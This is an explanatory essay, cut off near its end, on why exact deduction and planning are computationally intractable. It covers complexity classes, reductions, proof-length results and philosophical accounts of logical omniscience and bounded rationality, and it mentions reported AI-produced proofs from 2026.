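# Why exact deduction and planning are computationally intractable, and how limited agents manage with heuristics and stored plans

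## What does it mean to say that a problem is intractable?

Deduction means using truth-preserving rules to derive a sentence that must be true if the premises are. A passenger who knows that every train on a line stops at York, and that she is on one of them, can deduce that hers will stop there. Planning means searching for a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that reaches a goal or scores well in a given model of the world. A courier plans when he uses a map to work out the order in which to visit forty addresses.

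Small problems of deduction and planning can be solved with patience, by going through the possibilities one by one. But a courier with forty addresses to visit could order them in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, too many for any person or machine to check. A bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computing power, therefore uses methods that need less computation. A heuristic is an easily computed rule or estimate that guides a choice or a search without guaranteeing the best answer, such as always driving to the nearest address not yet visited. A cached plan is a plan, a rule of action or a conclusion that an agent computed earlier and reuses without deriving it again, as when the courier drives exactly the same round this Tuesday as last Tuesday.

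Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. It developed out of computability theory, whose founders cared only whether a method exists at all. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether that sentence is true under every interpretation. No amount of speed or memory would make such a procedure possible. But as Aaronson (2011) observed in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, almost all the problems that people want to solve are computable in Turing's sense. What matters in practice is whether a computer can solve them efficiently.

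In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel recognized the gap between solving a problem in principle and solving it in practice. He considered the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a formal system of mathematics. This can always be settled by listing every string of up to n symbols and checking whether any of them is a valid proof. But if the symbols are bits, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n alone, and for n = 1,000 a computer could not finish the list before the stars burn out. Gödel could not rule out a much faster method whose running time grows only like n or n². Such a method, he wrote, would let machines take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

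### Problems, sizes and growth

In this theory, a *problem* is a general question with infinitely many cases, and an *instance* is one of those cases. "Given some cities, the distances between them and a budget, is there a round trip through all of them within the budget?" is a problem, called the travelling salesman problem. The courier's forty addresses with a limit of ninety kilometres are an instance. Only problems are hard or easy in the theory's sense, because the difficulty lies in building one method that works for every instance. Somebody can always solve a particular instance once and write the answer in a table, and Mole (2025) points out in *Computational Complexity* that computers are good at looking up stored answers even where they would be bad at calculating them.

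The *input size*, usually written n, is the length of the instance's description. For a number, this is the count of its digits, not its value. Finding a factor of a number by trying every smaller number can take about as many divisions as the number itself, and a number with n binary digits can be nearly as large as 2ⁿ. For a number with 400 decimal digits, this can mean as many as about 10⁴⁰⁰ divisions, more than any computer could finish. Euclid's method for checking whether two numbers share a factor needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, so it is practical for any two numbers that someone can write down.

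Instances of the same size can differ in difficulty, so theorists usually judge a method by its *worst case*, the number of steps it takes on the hardest instance of size n. Growth is *polynomial* if that number is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is *exponential* if the number grows like 2ⁿ. Doubling n multiplies n² by four, whereas adding just 1 to n doubles 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, n² and 2ⁿ compare as follows.

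| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.07 billion | 1.07 seconds |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The last entry is about 2,900 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware only slightly increases the input size that the exponential method can handle. On a machine a thousand times faster, it can handle inputs about ten units longer in the same time, while the n² method can handle inputs about thirty-two times as long.

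Better algorithms help more, but only up to a point. Checking every tour of 20 cities takes about 77 years at a billion tours a second. In 1962 Richard Bellman showed how to solve the smaller sub-tours once, store their lengths and build on them, which reduces the work to roughly 2ⁿ × n² steps for n cities. At a billion steps a second, 20 cities then take less than half a second, but 50 take 89 years. The number of steps still grows faster than any polynomial in n. A problem is intractable when the resources needed by every method grow this way, even though the problem is solvable in principle.

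### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems that machines can solve within a given budget of time or memory.

**P** is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. One example is matching job candidates to posts, given a list of who is suited to which. The number of ways to match them grows very fast as candidates and posts are added, but Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 that even a more general version of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

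**NP** contains the problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a machine can check in polynomial time. Mole's example is a subway network: is there a route that visits every station exactly once? Finding one may take a long search, but anybody who has a route in hand can check it by following it on the map. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".)

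**coNP** contains the problems whose *no*-answers have such certificates. Suppose an organiser suspects that every timetable for a conference puts some speaker in two rooms at once. One timetable without a clash proves her wrong. If she is right, no known form of proof is guaranteed to be short. Deduction in simple logics is similar, because a conclusion follows only if it holds in every case where the premises do, so a single counterexample refutes it.

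**PSPACE** contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go on an n-by-n board when the game is limited to n² rounds. A winning strategy must include a response to every move the opponent could make, at every stage of the game. But a machine can examine the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. Many planning problems resemble such games.

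**EXPTIME** contains the problems solvable in exponential time, such as chess on an n-by-n board with no cap on the length of a game. A game may pass through an enormous number of positions, but only exponentially many exist, so a machine with exponential time can work through them all.

### Reduction and completeness

Theorists compare the difficulty of two problems by translating one into the other. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If there is a fast method for B, we can solve A quickly too, by translating each instance and then running the method for B. So B is at least as hard as A, ignoring polynomial differences in running time.

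The trick works between problems that look unrelated. In 3-SAT, a version of the *satisfiability* problem (SAT), an instance is a list of demands about true-or-false statements, and each demand offers three alternatives:

- p, or q, or r
- not p, or q, or not r
- p, or not q, or not r

Suppose we have a list of demands, each of which is met if at least one of its three alternatives is true. The first problem is whether we can make each statement true or false so that all the demands are met. The second is whether a host can invite k guests from a long list so that no two of them are enemies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a reduction from the first problem to the second (there in terms of points and lines). Each demand becomes three guests, who are named after its alternatives and are all enemies of one another. Any two guests whose names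 contradict each other, such as "p" and "not p", are also enemies, and k is the number of demands. The host can then invite k guests exactly when all the demands can be met.

The host can take at most one guest from each trio, so to reach k she must take exactly one from each. Her list never includes both a statement and its denial, so all the statements on it can be true together, which meets every demand. Conversely, any way of meeting the demands gives her one acceptable guest per trio. Here she can take "p", then "q", then "p" again from the third trio, which corresponds to making p and q true. A fast method for guest lists would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT.

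A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently proved that SAT is NP-complete. For any problem in NP, some machine checks certificates in polynomial time. Cook and Levin showed how to write the statement "some certificate makes this machine accept" as a logical formula of polynomial length, which is satisfiable exactly when such a certificate exists. Richard Karp listed 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, and the travelling salesman problem is also NP-complete. Because reductions can be chained, a polynomial method for any one of these problems would give a polynomial method for every problem in NP.

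### What is proved and what is only believed

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Problems in NP need only polynomial memory because a machine can try every certificate in turn, erasing each before the next. A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, and it will loop forever if it repeats one, so if it halts, it must do so within exponential time.

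In this chain, P and EXPTIME have been proved to differ. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 that a sufficiently larger time limit always lets machines solve more problems. Their argument adapts Turing's proof about halting. It uses a machine that takes the text of any program, runs the program on that text up to the smaller time limit, and outputs the opposite answer. Every program that finishes within the smaller limit gives a different answer from this machine when the input is the program's own text, so no such program solves the same problem as the machine. The machine needs only a little more time than the programs it runs. Exponential time exceeds polynomial time by far more than that, so P differs from EXPTIME, and EXPTIME-complete problems are intractable without any further assumption.

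It follows that at least one of the three inclusions from P up to EXPTIME is strict, but nobody has proved which. Nor has anyone proved that NP differs from coNP. Calling a problem NP-hard therefore means that it is intractable *if* P differs from NP. PSPACE-complete problems are intractable if P differs from PSPACE, which is a weaker assumption because P could still differ from PSPACE even if P and NP were equal.

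Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ. The question was still open when the article appeared on 28 November 2026. The evidence for this belief is indirect. People in many fields have spent decades looking for a fast method for one NP-complete problem or another, and none has succeeded, though a fast method for any one of these problems would have given a fast method for all of them.

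On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that the claimed method is subexponential but not polynomial, so it does not settle whether P equals NP. (For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than 2ⁿ but eventually exceeds every polynomial.) According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepted a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Two of the researchers who formulated the hypothesis were helping to organise an outside review, which was still pending in early November. If the proof stands, the 2ⁿ column of the table overstates the time needed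 to solve 3-SAT on large inputs, but 3-SAT is still intractable unless P equals NP.

Then, on 23 November, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each released a proof that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The proofs establish that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a quantity defined on a square grid of numbers. Anthropic's proof had passed Lean, though its documentation stated that no human mathematician had checked it, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* noted. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that the result does not carry over to P versus NP because computations that may only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary ones. He considers P versus NP still far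 out of reach. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote a day later that he now feels a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", though neither he nor Fortnow claims to have one.

### Polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible"

The *Cobham-Edmonds thesis* connects theorems about polynomial time to what an agent can get done. It says that a problem is feasible if and only if it can be solved in polynomial time, and is named after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who put it forward in 1965. The thesis can't be proved, because "feasible" is an everyday notion, but there are mathematical and practical reasons to accept it. Ordinary models of a computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so P is the same for all of them. Experience also supports the thesis, since the problems that people can solve on a large scale have mostly turned out to have polynomial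 methods with modest exponents.

Mole interprets the thesis more physically, as the claim that no system of human scale, including the brain, is exponentially faster than Turing's simple model of a computer. Quantum computers are the most likely exception. Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for factoring integers on a quantum computer, and nobody has published one for ordinary computers.

The thesis that polynomial time means feasible is weakest for inputs of moderate size. Aaronson compares a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The exponential method counts as infeasible, though at n = 1,000,000 the formula gives barely more than one step. The polynomial method counts as feasible, though at n = 2 the number of steps already has 3,011 digits. In a less extreme case, n¹⁰ is polynomial, but 2ⁿ is smaller for every whole number n from 2 to 58. For the same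 reason, a proof that P equals NP would not necessarily have practical effects, since the polynomial might be too large to be useful. Basu and Sabin make the same point about encryption.

A hardness theorem therefore describes how difficulty grows with problem size in the hardest instances, which an agent may seldom meet. It does not show that the agent's current problem is too big. Mole gives the good example of checking beliefs for consistency. This may be infeasible for arbitrary sets of sentences, but it is easy for a set small enough to hold in working memory, since seven true-or-false statements allow only 128 combinations. A hundred such statements allow 2¹⁰⁰, the number in the table's last row.

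## How hard is it to work out what follows from a set of beliefs?

Suppose somebody believes that if Ana's train is late, she misses a meeting, and that if she misses the meeting, her client complains. A truth table shows whether it follows that if the train is late, the client complains. It lists every combination of true and false for the three simple statements involved.

| Train is late | Ana misses meeting | Client complains | If late, she misses it | If she misses it, client complains | If late, client complains |
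|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

Both beliefs are true in the first, fifth, seventh and eighth rows. The conclusion is true in all four, so it follows. "If the client complains, the train was late" does not follow, because it is false in the fifth row, where the client complains although the train is on time.

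The same table shows whether a set of beliefs is consistent, meaning that at least one row makes all of them true. Deduction and consistency checking are the same task, because a conclusion follows from some beliefs exactly when adding its denial makes them inconsistent. If our believer also thought that the train was late and that the client would not complain, no row would make all her beliefs true.

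Checking one row of a truth table takes little work, but each additional simple statement doubles the number of rows, because every old row splits into one where the new statement is true and one where it is false. A table for n statements therefore has 2ⁿ rows, or about 1.1 trillion for forty statements.

### The largest truth table that a computer could finish

The philosopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, worked out when this growth would defeat even an ideal computer. His computer checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is long enough for the computer to check just under 2 × 10⁴¹ rows. A table for 138 simple statements has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows, so the computer would still be checking whether a set of beliefs built from those statements is consistent.

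The figure of 138 is only just right, because the computer would have finished the table for 137 statements. (The article mistakenly gives 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds for one check, but uses the right speed in the rest of the calculation.) If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated, the computer has had time for about 1.3 × 10⁴¹ rows, enough to finish the table for 136 statements but not 137. More hardware would hardly help, since even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons in the observable universe were a computer of this kind, and they shared the work perfectly, they could only finish the table for 402 statements.

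People believe far more than that. Cherniak guessed that an adult has about 100,000 items of general knowledge and 2 million memories of particular events. He got the second figure by assuming that a person lives seventy years, spends a third of that time in dreamless sleep, learns one new thing a minute the rest of the time, and forgets nine-tenths of it.

However, we can use separate tables for beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as Ana's client and the diet of whales. If 138 statements fall into 23 unrelated groups of six, we need only 23 tables of 64 rows, or 1,472 rows in total. Beliefs that link the groups reduce this saving. If a belief links two groups, we have to check their twelve statements together, which takes 4,096 rows.

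A truth table can be a silly method even when all the statements are connected. Suppose we have a chain of 137 beliefs like the two about Ana: if the first statement is true, so is the second, if the second is true, so is the third, and so on up to the 138th. Cherniak's computer could not finish the table, but anyone who learns that the first statement is true can reach the last one in 137 easy steps. His calculation therefore shows only that truth tables are hopeless. Whether a better method exists depends on what kinds of beliefs we allow.

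### Which logics are easy and which are hard

The chain is made of *Horn clauses*, which are named after the logician Alfred Horn. For our purposes, a Horn clause is either a plain fact or a rule of the form "if A and B and C, then D", with any number of conditions but only one conclusion. There is a simple method for working out what follows from them:

1. List the facts.
2. Go through the rules, and whenever all the conditions of a rule are on the list, add its conclusion.
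3. Repeat until a whole pass adds nothing new.

Each pass except the last adds at least one statement, so with 138 statements and 1,000 rules, the method needs at most 139 passes, or 139,000 rule checks. The method also finds every statement that follows. If we treat the statements on the final list as true and all the others as false, every rule holds, so none of the others has to be true.

Horn clauses are easy to reason with because they never have an "or" in their conclusions. Suppose someone believes "if the alarm rings, there is a fire or a fault in the wiring". When the alarm rings, she has to work out what follows from each possibility, and she can accept only what follows from both. With twenty beliefs like this, she may have to consider 2²⁰ combinations, or over a million.

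Deduction in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is coNP-complete. This result comes from Cook's theorem that satisfiability is NP-complete, because a conclusion follows from a set of beliefs exactly when the beliefs and the conclusion's negation cannot all be true together. Modern satisfiability solvers often skip most combinations of truth values, but no known method answers every such question in polynomial time.

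Deduction gets harder still in languages that can express more. The table below is based on results collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Language | Example of what it can express | Deciding whether a conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|
| Horn clauses | If it rains and the pump fails, the cellar floods | polynomial time |
| Propositional logic | The pump or the fuse has failed | coNP-complete |
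| Logic of what two or more agents know | Ana knows that Ben does not know the code | PSPACE-complete |
| The same logic with common knowledge | Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on | EXPTIME-complete |
| Monadic first-order logic | Every whale is a mammal | coNEXP-complete |
| Full first-order logic | Everyone trusts somebody older | undecidable |

The class coNEXP, which is like coNP except that certificates may be exponentially long, contains every problem in EXPTIME. Deduction with common knowledge and deduction in monadic first-order logic are therefore provably intractable, whereas deduction in propositional logic or in the logic of several agents' knowledge has been shown to be intractable only under unproved assumptions.

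Monadic first-order logic can describe things one at a time ("is a whale", "is a mammal") but cannot relate them to each other ("is heavier than"). With three descriptions, such as whale, mammal and fish, there are eight kinds of thing, because each description either applies or does not. This logic cannot distinguish two things of the same kind, so we can describe a possible world by listing which of the eight kinds exist in it. At least one must exist, so there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible worlds. With seven descriptions there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which Cherniak's computer could still check at one per cycle. With eight there are about 10⁷⁷, far too many for it to check.

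Full first-order logic adds relations, and checking a finite list of possible worlds is then no longer enough. For example, three simple beliefs can all be true only if there are infinitely many events: every event has a later event, no event is later than itself, and if B is later than A and C is later than B, then C is later than A.

Turing used relations to describe the run of a computer, with one sentence for each of the machine's rules. He wrote the sentences so that "the machine eventually stops" follows from them exactly when the machine does stop. We could therefore use a general method for first-order deduction to determine which machines stop, but Turing had already proved that no method can do this. A computer that lists all proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that does follow, but if the conclusion does not follow, the search may never end,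 and we cannot tell in general whether to keep waiting.

Deduction tends to be harder in a more cautious logic, which accepts fewer inferences. Intuitionistic logic rejects the principle that every statement is either true or false, and deciding what is valid in its propositional part is PSPACE-complete. The main relevance logics require premises to have something to do with the conclusion, and validity in them is undecidable even without "all" and "some". Unlike Horn clauses, which make deduction easy by restricting which beliefs we can state, these logics restrict which inferences we can draw, and so remove shortcuts that a classical reasoner could use.

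### Gödel's question about short proofs

The undecidability of first-order logic, known since 1936, has caused mathematicians little trouble, partly because they care only about proofs that somebody could read. This is why the problem in Gödel's letter to von Neumann, whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, matters so much. Suppose no human could ever understand a proof of 100 million symbols, which is about 25,000 pages. If a machine reported that a conjecture had no proof of that length or shorter, then in Gödel's view there would be no reason to think about it further, since nobody could follow a longer proof. He explicitly left mathematicians only the task of choosing the axioms.

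A proof of at most n symbols can be checked quickly, so Gödel's problem belongs to NP, as long as we count n as part of the problem's size. The problem is also NP-hard for any reliable system in which we can do basic mathematics. If a list of demands can be met, a short proof of this gives a way to meet them and checks each demand in turn. If the demands cannot be met, a reliable system contains no proof that they can. A fast method for telling whether short proofs exist would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem quickly, so Gödel's problem can be solved in polynomial time if and only if P equals NP.

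At a billion steps a second, a method that takes n² steps, as Gödel imagined, would need 116 days for 100 million symbols, while one that takes n³ steps would need about 32 million years. If P equals NP, propositional deduction also takes polynomial time, because a method that can tell whether a counterexample exists can also tell when none does. First-order deduction would still be undecidable, because its proofs can have any length.

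### When no short proof exists

Even a perfect search for proofs is useless if the shortest proof is too long to write down. In 1979 Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether every valid formula of propositional logic (one that is true in every row of its truth table) has a reasonably short proof. They counted any way of writing proofs as a *proof system* if a machine can check the proofs in polynomial time, every valid formula has a proof, and no other formula does. A completed truth table is a proof in this sense, though a long one.

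Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system gives every valid formula a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP equals coNP. If such a system existed, its proofs would be short certificates of validity. Validity is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would then have short certificates for its yes-answers, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, valid formulas have short certificates that a machine can check, and these certificates form a proof system.

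Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they are right, then in every proof system some valid formulas have no short proof. Even an agent that could instantly find the shortest proof of any valid formula could not write these proofs out, because they are too long.

Nobody has proved this for all proof systems, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that it is true of *resolution*, the system on which many automated theorem provers are based. Resolution works on lists of alternatives and has one rule. From "p or q" and "not p or r", we can infer "q or r", because r must be true if p is true, and q must be true if p is false. To prove a formula, we assume it is false and apply the rule until we reach a contradiction.

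Haken's example was the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes and every pigeon is in a hole, then two pigeons share one. For three pigeons a, b and c and two holes, let "a1" mean that pigeon a is in hole 1, and so on. The principle then becomes this formula:

If (a1 or a2) and (b1 or b2) and (c1 or c2), then (a1 and b1) or (a1 and c1) or (b1 and c1) or (a2 and b2) or (a2 and c2) or (b2 and c2).

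To prove it by resolution, we assume that every pigeon has a hole and that no two share one. Then we can reason as follows:

1. From "b1 or b2" and "not a1 or not b1", infer "not a1 or b2". (If a is in hole 1, b must be in hole 2.)
2. From "c1 or c2" and "not a1 or not c1", infer "not a1 or c2".
3. From "not a1 or b2" and "not b2 or not c2", infer "not a1 or not c2".
4. From "not a1 or c2" and "not a1 or not c2", infer "not a1".

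Four more steps of the same kind give "not a2". The last two steps combine these results with "a1 or a2" to reach a contradiction, so the whole proof takes ten steps.

The formula grows slowly as we add holes. For ten holes and eleven pigeons, it has 110 simple statements, and assuming it false gives 561 lists of alternatives to start from. But Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes. His theorem does not depend on P differing from NP. So a prover restricted to resolution cannot handle a large pigeonhole formula, however well it searches, because no short proof exists.

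### How a better language shortens a proof

People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they count 101 pigeons and 100 holes and see that 101 is more than 100. Each line of a resolution proof is only a list of alternatives about particular pigeons and holes, so we cannot easily express a total.

In 1976 Cook showed that resolution can prove the principle in polynomial length if it is also allowed to introduce new letters as abbreviations. We remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, we move it to the hole that the last pigeon left. Every remaining pigeon still has a hole, and if no two shared a hole before the move, no two share one now. A new letter can abbreviate "pigeon a is in hole 1 after the move", which means that a was there already, or that a was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole 1. We can then treat the new letters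 as we treated the old ones, with one pigeon and one hole fewer. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in a single hole, so they share it.

Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary textbook systems of propositional logic also have polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle. In these systems a line can be any formula, so one can write formulas that express the number of pigeons and reason about the totals. The difficulty of proving the principle in resolution therefore comes from the limits of resolution.

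Nobody has proved that any family of valid formulas needs very long proofs in the textbook systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some formulas with fewer than 100 simple statements probably have only astronomically long proofs in natural deduction, the system that many logic courses teach. This is a reasonable guess if NP differs from coNP, but it doesn't follow from that conjecture, which implies nothing about formulas of one particular size.

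A *lemma*, an intermediate result that we prove once and use again, can save as much as an abbreviation. Suppose that whenever a domino falls, the next one falls too. We could apply this rule 1,048,576 times to show that pushing the first domino brings down the one 1,048,576 places further on. Or we could use the rule twice to prove that whenever a domino falls, the one two places on falls too. Using that lemma twice gives us a lemma about four places, using that one twice gives us a lemma about eight, and so on. The twentieth lemma covers 1,048,576 places, and we apply it to the first domino. The whole proof takes 41 uses of the rule or a lemma instead of more than a million.

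### When a short proof exists but is hard to find

The domino lemmas are easy to think of, but in general a short proof may be hard to find among an enormous number of useless ones. Theorists call a proof system *automatable* if some method finds proofs in time polynomial in the combined size of the formula and its shortest proof. This standard is generous because it lets the method take a long time when every proof is long, and lets it find a proof considerably longer than the shortest one.

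Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in *Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard* (2019) that resolution fails even this standard unless P equals NP. They showed how to translate any formula F into a formula G, which expresses, roughly, that F has a short resolution proof of contradiction. If some assignment of true and false satisfies F, then F has no proof of contradiction. We can show this briefly by following the assignment through the supposed proof line by line, because every line has to be true under the assignment, but the last line is a contradiction. So G has a short resolution proof of contradiction. If no assignment satisfies F, G has no such short proof.

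A method that automated resolution would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. We could run it on G for as long as it would need if G had a short proof. If it found a proof in that time, F would be satisfiable; otherwise F would be unsatisfiable. Even if we knew that a formula had a short resolution proof, we could not count on finding that proof, or one only polynomially longer, in polynomial time.

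Switching to a stronger proof system does not seem to solve this problem. Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz showed in 2000 that the textbook systems are not automatable either, if factoring a certain kind of large integer is as hard as cryptographers believe. These systems have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, and resolution does not. But they also allow many more formulas as intermediate steps, and a reasoner still has to work out which to try.

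## Can an agent be rational without knowing the consequences of its beliefs?

Suppose we ask Maya, who knows the rules of arithmetic, whether 1591 is prime. She could find out by dividing it by each prime in turn until she found that it equals 37 × 43. Until she does this, she doesn't know the answer, even though it follows from rules she knows. Few people would call her irrational, but according to the standard theories of knowledge and rational belief, a rational agent in her position already knows that 1591 is not prime.

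The standard logic of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this logic, an agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world that her information leaves open. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, point to two principles that nearly all later versions share:

- An agent knows every sentence that is provable in the logic.
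- An agent who knows A, and knows that if A then B, also knows B.

Suppose B follows from A by a proof a million steps long. Then "if A, then B" is provable, so the agent knows it. If she also knows A, she knows B. She therefore knows everything that follows from what she knows, which makes her *logically omniscient*.

Bayesian theories, which measure an agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, have the same consequence. Their axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and a conclusion can never be less probable than a premise that implies it. Since Maya is certain of the rules of arithmetic, she must also be certain that 1591 is not prime. The usual argument for the axioms is that somebody whose probabilities break them will accept bets that are bound to lose money. For example, if Maya pays 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if 1591 is prime, she is bound to lose her 30 cents.

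### What kind of idealisation is omniscience?

In 1991 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what kind of idealisation it is to assume that a rational agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, and whether anyone can defend it. It might be a simplification, like the frictionless surfaces of introductory physics. But *Resource Bounded Agents*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that physicists later add friction to make their predictions more accurate, whereas philosophers often treat their results about ideal agents as final.

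Ignoring the effort of reasoning, as physicists ignore friction, is reasonable only when the effort is small, and it is often large. Artemov and Kuznets compare chess with noughts and crosses. The best strategy in each game follows from the rules, so players who knew every consequence of the rules would play both perfectly. A theory that assumes such players can't explain why an adult ever loses at noughts and crosses, or why chess is so much harder.

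The logic might instead describe the information an agent has, whether or not she can use it. Everything Maya needs to find the factors of 1591 is in the number itself. Such a theory is legitimate, but we can't use it to predict what she will say or do. It also leaves no room for thinking. Aaronson credits Stalnaker with the point that omniscient agents would have no reason to contemplate facts they already know.

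Some apparent failures of logical omniscience come from not knowing what a word means, but others come from not putting together facts one already knows. *Logical omniscience*, by the philosopher Schwarz, gives an example of each. Somebody might not know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces because he doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means. Schwarz also imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. If we explained the mistake to him one move at a time, he would already know every fact we mentioned.

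This is a problem for theories that avoid omniscience by adding impossible worlds, such as a world where 1591 is prime. A careless chess player does not believe in some strange situation where his opponent's bishop can't move. Bjerring points out in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that if anything can be true in an impossible world, the theory describes agents who can't make even the most elementary deductions. In 1982 David Lewis suggested instead that people's beliefs are divided into fragments, which they do not always combine. Schwarz finds this more promising but still too crude, since people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight.

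### Minimal rationality

Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he looks inside, holding a lit match for light. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, attributes the mistake to how people store their beliefs. A person can think about only about six items at once, and can reason only from those. The rest are in long-term memory, which is organised by subject. Because Smith needed light, he searched his beliefs about sources of light and not those about what starts fires, so he never connected the match's flame with the danger of igniting petrol.

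Nobody has time to search the whole of memory before every decision, so people need to divide it into something like files. Large files take longer to search, but small ones make a person more likely to look in the wrong file. Whatever the size, people tend to miss connections between files. For example, for at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that bacteria are not growing where a spot is clear. They apparently saw the spots as a laboratory nuisance, and did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria from growing.

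Smith could have believed both that flames ignite petrol and that his match had a flame, even though he failed to draw the obvious conclusion. Everybody fails to draw some useful conclusions from their beliefs, so if having beliefs required drawing every useful conclusion, nobody would have any. But if a creature never drew any conclusions and never removed any contradictions, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs.

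Cherniak therefore requires a rational agent to make some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them, but it need not make or remove them all. According to *Feasible Inferences* (Cherniak, 1981), a rational agent may be unable to make a particular inference, as long as it can make some others.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that these conditions are too weak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with somebody who meets the condition on consistency by removing a few contradictions, but only on Tuesdays. Cherniak answers by expecting an agent to do more with the beliefs it is currently thinking about. Suppose that in a long derivation Jones proves that a = b, and many pages later that b = c. He might understandably still wonder whether a = c. But if he had both equations in mind and still couldn't see that a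 = c, we would start to doubt that he understood them. So we can't tell from logic alone what an agent must infer, because this depends partly on how its memory works and which inferences it finds hard.

### Probabilities for people who have not done the sum

The philosopher Ian Hacking relaxed the axioms of probability in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). In his version, Maya has to give a sentence probability 1 only if she knows that it is true. She has to add the probabilities of two sentences to get the probability that one or the other is true only if she knows that they can't both be true. She can also know A, and know that if A then B, without knowing B, because she has not thought of putting them together.

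If Maya knows roughly how common primes are, she can now treat 1591 as a random draw from the numbers near it. It ends in 1, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it. Of the 80 numbers between 1500 and 1700 that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, 27 are prime, so a sensible probability is about 0.34. Then she adds up the digits and gets 16, so 3 does not divide it either. Half of the 54 numbers that also pass this test are prime, so her probability should rise to 0.5. It should keep rising as she rules out 7, 11 and the next few primes, then drop to 0 when she finds that 37 divides 1591.

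Hacking's axioms also fit the betting argument. A ticket that pays if 1591 is prime is bound to lose, but Maya can't tell until she tries dividing 1591 by 37, and neither can a bookmaker who has done no more arithmetic than she has. The argument shows only that she shouldn't accept bets she can see are bound to lose.

However, Hacking's axioms constrain Maya's probabilities given the deductions she has made, but don't require her to make any. If she never divides 1591 by anything, she can keep her 0.34 forever and still satisfy them.

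### When is it too expensive to work out what one knows?

Artemov and Kuznets give an exact condition for when a theory credits an agent with too much knowledge. They consider a logic together with a proof system in Cook and Reckhow's sense. Some sentences of the logic are knowledge claims, each of which states that the agent knows some sentence F. They then define two tests:

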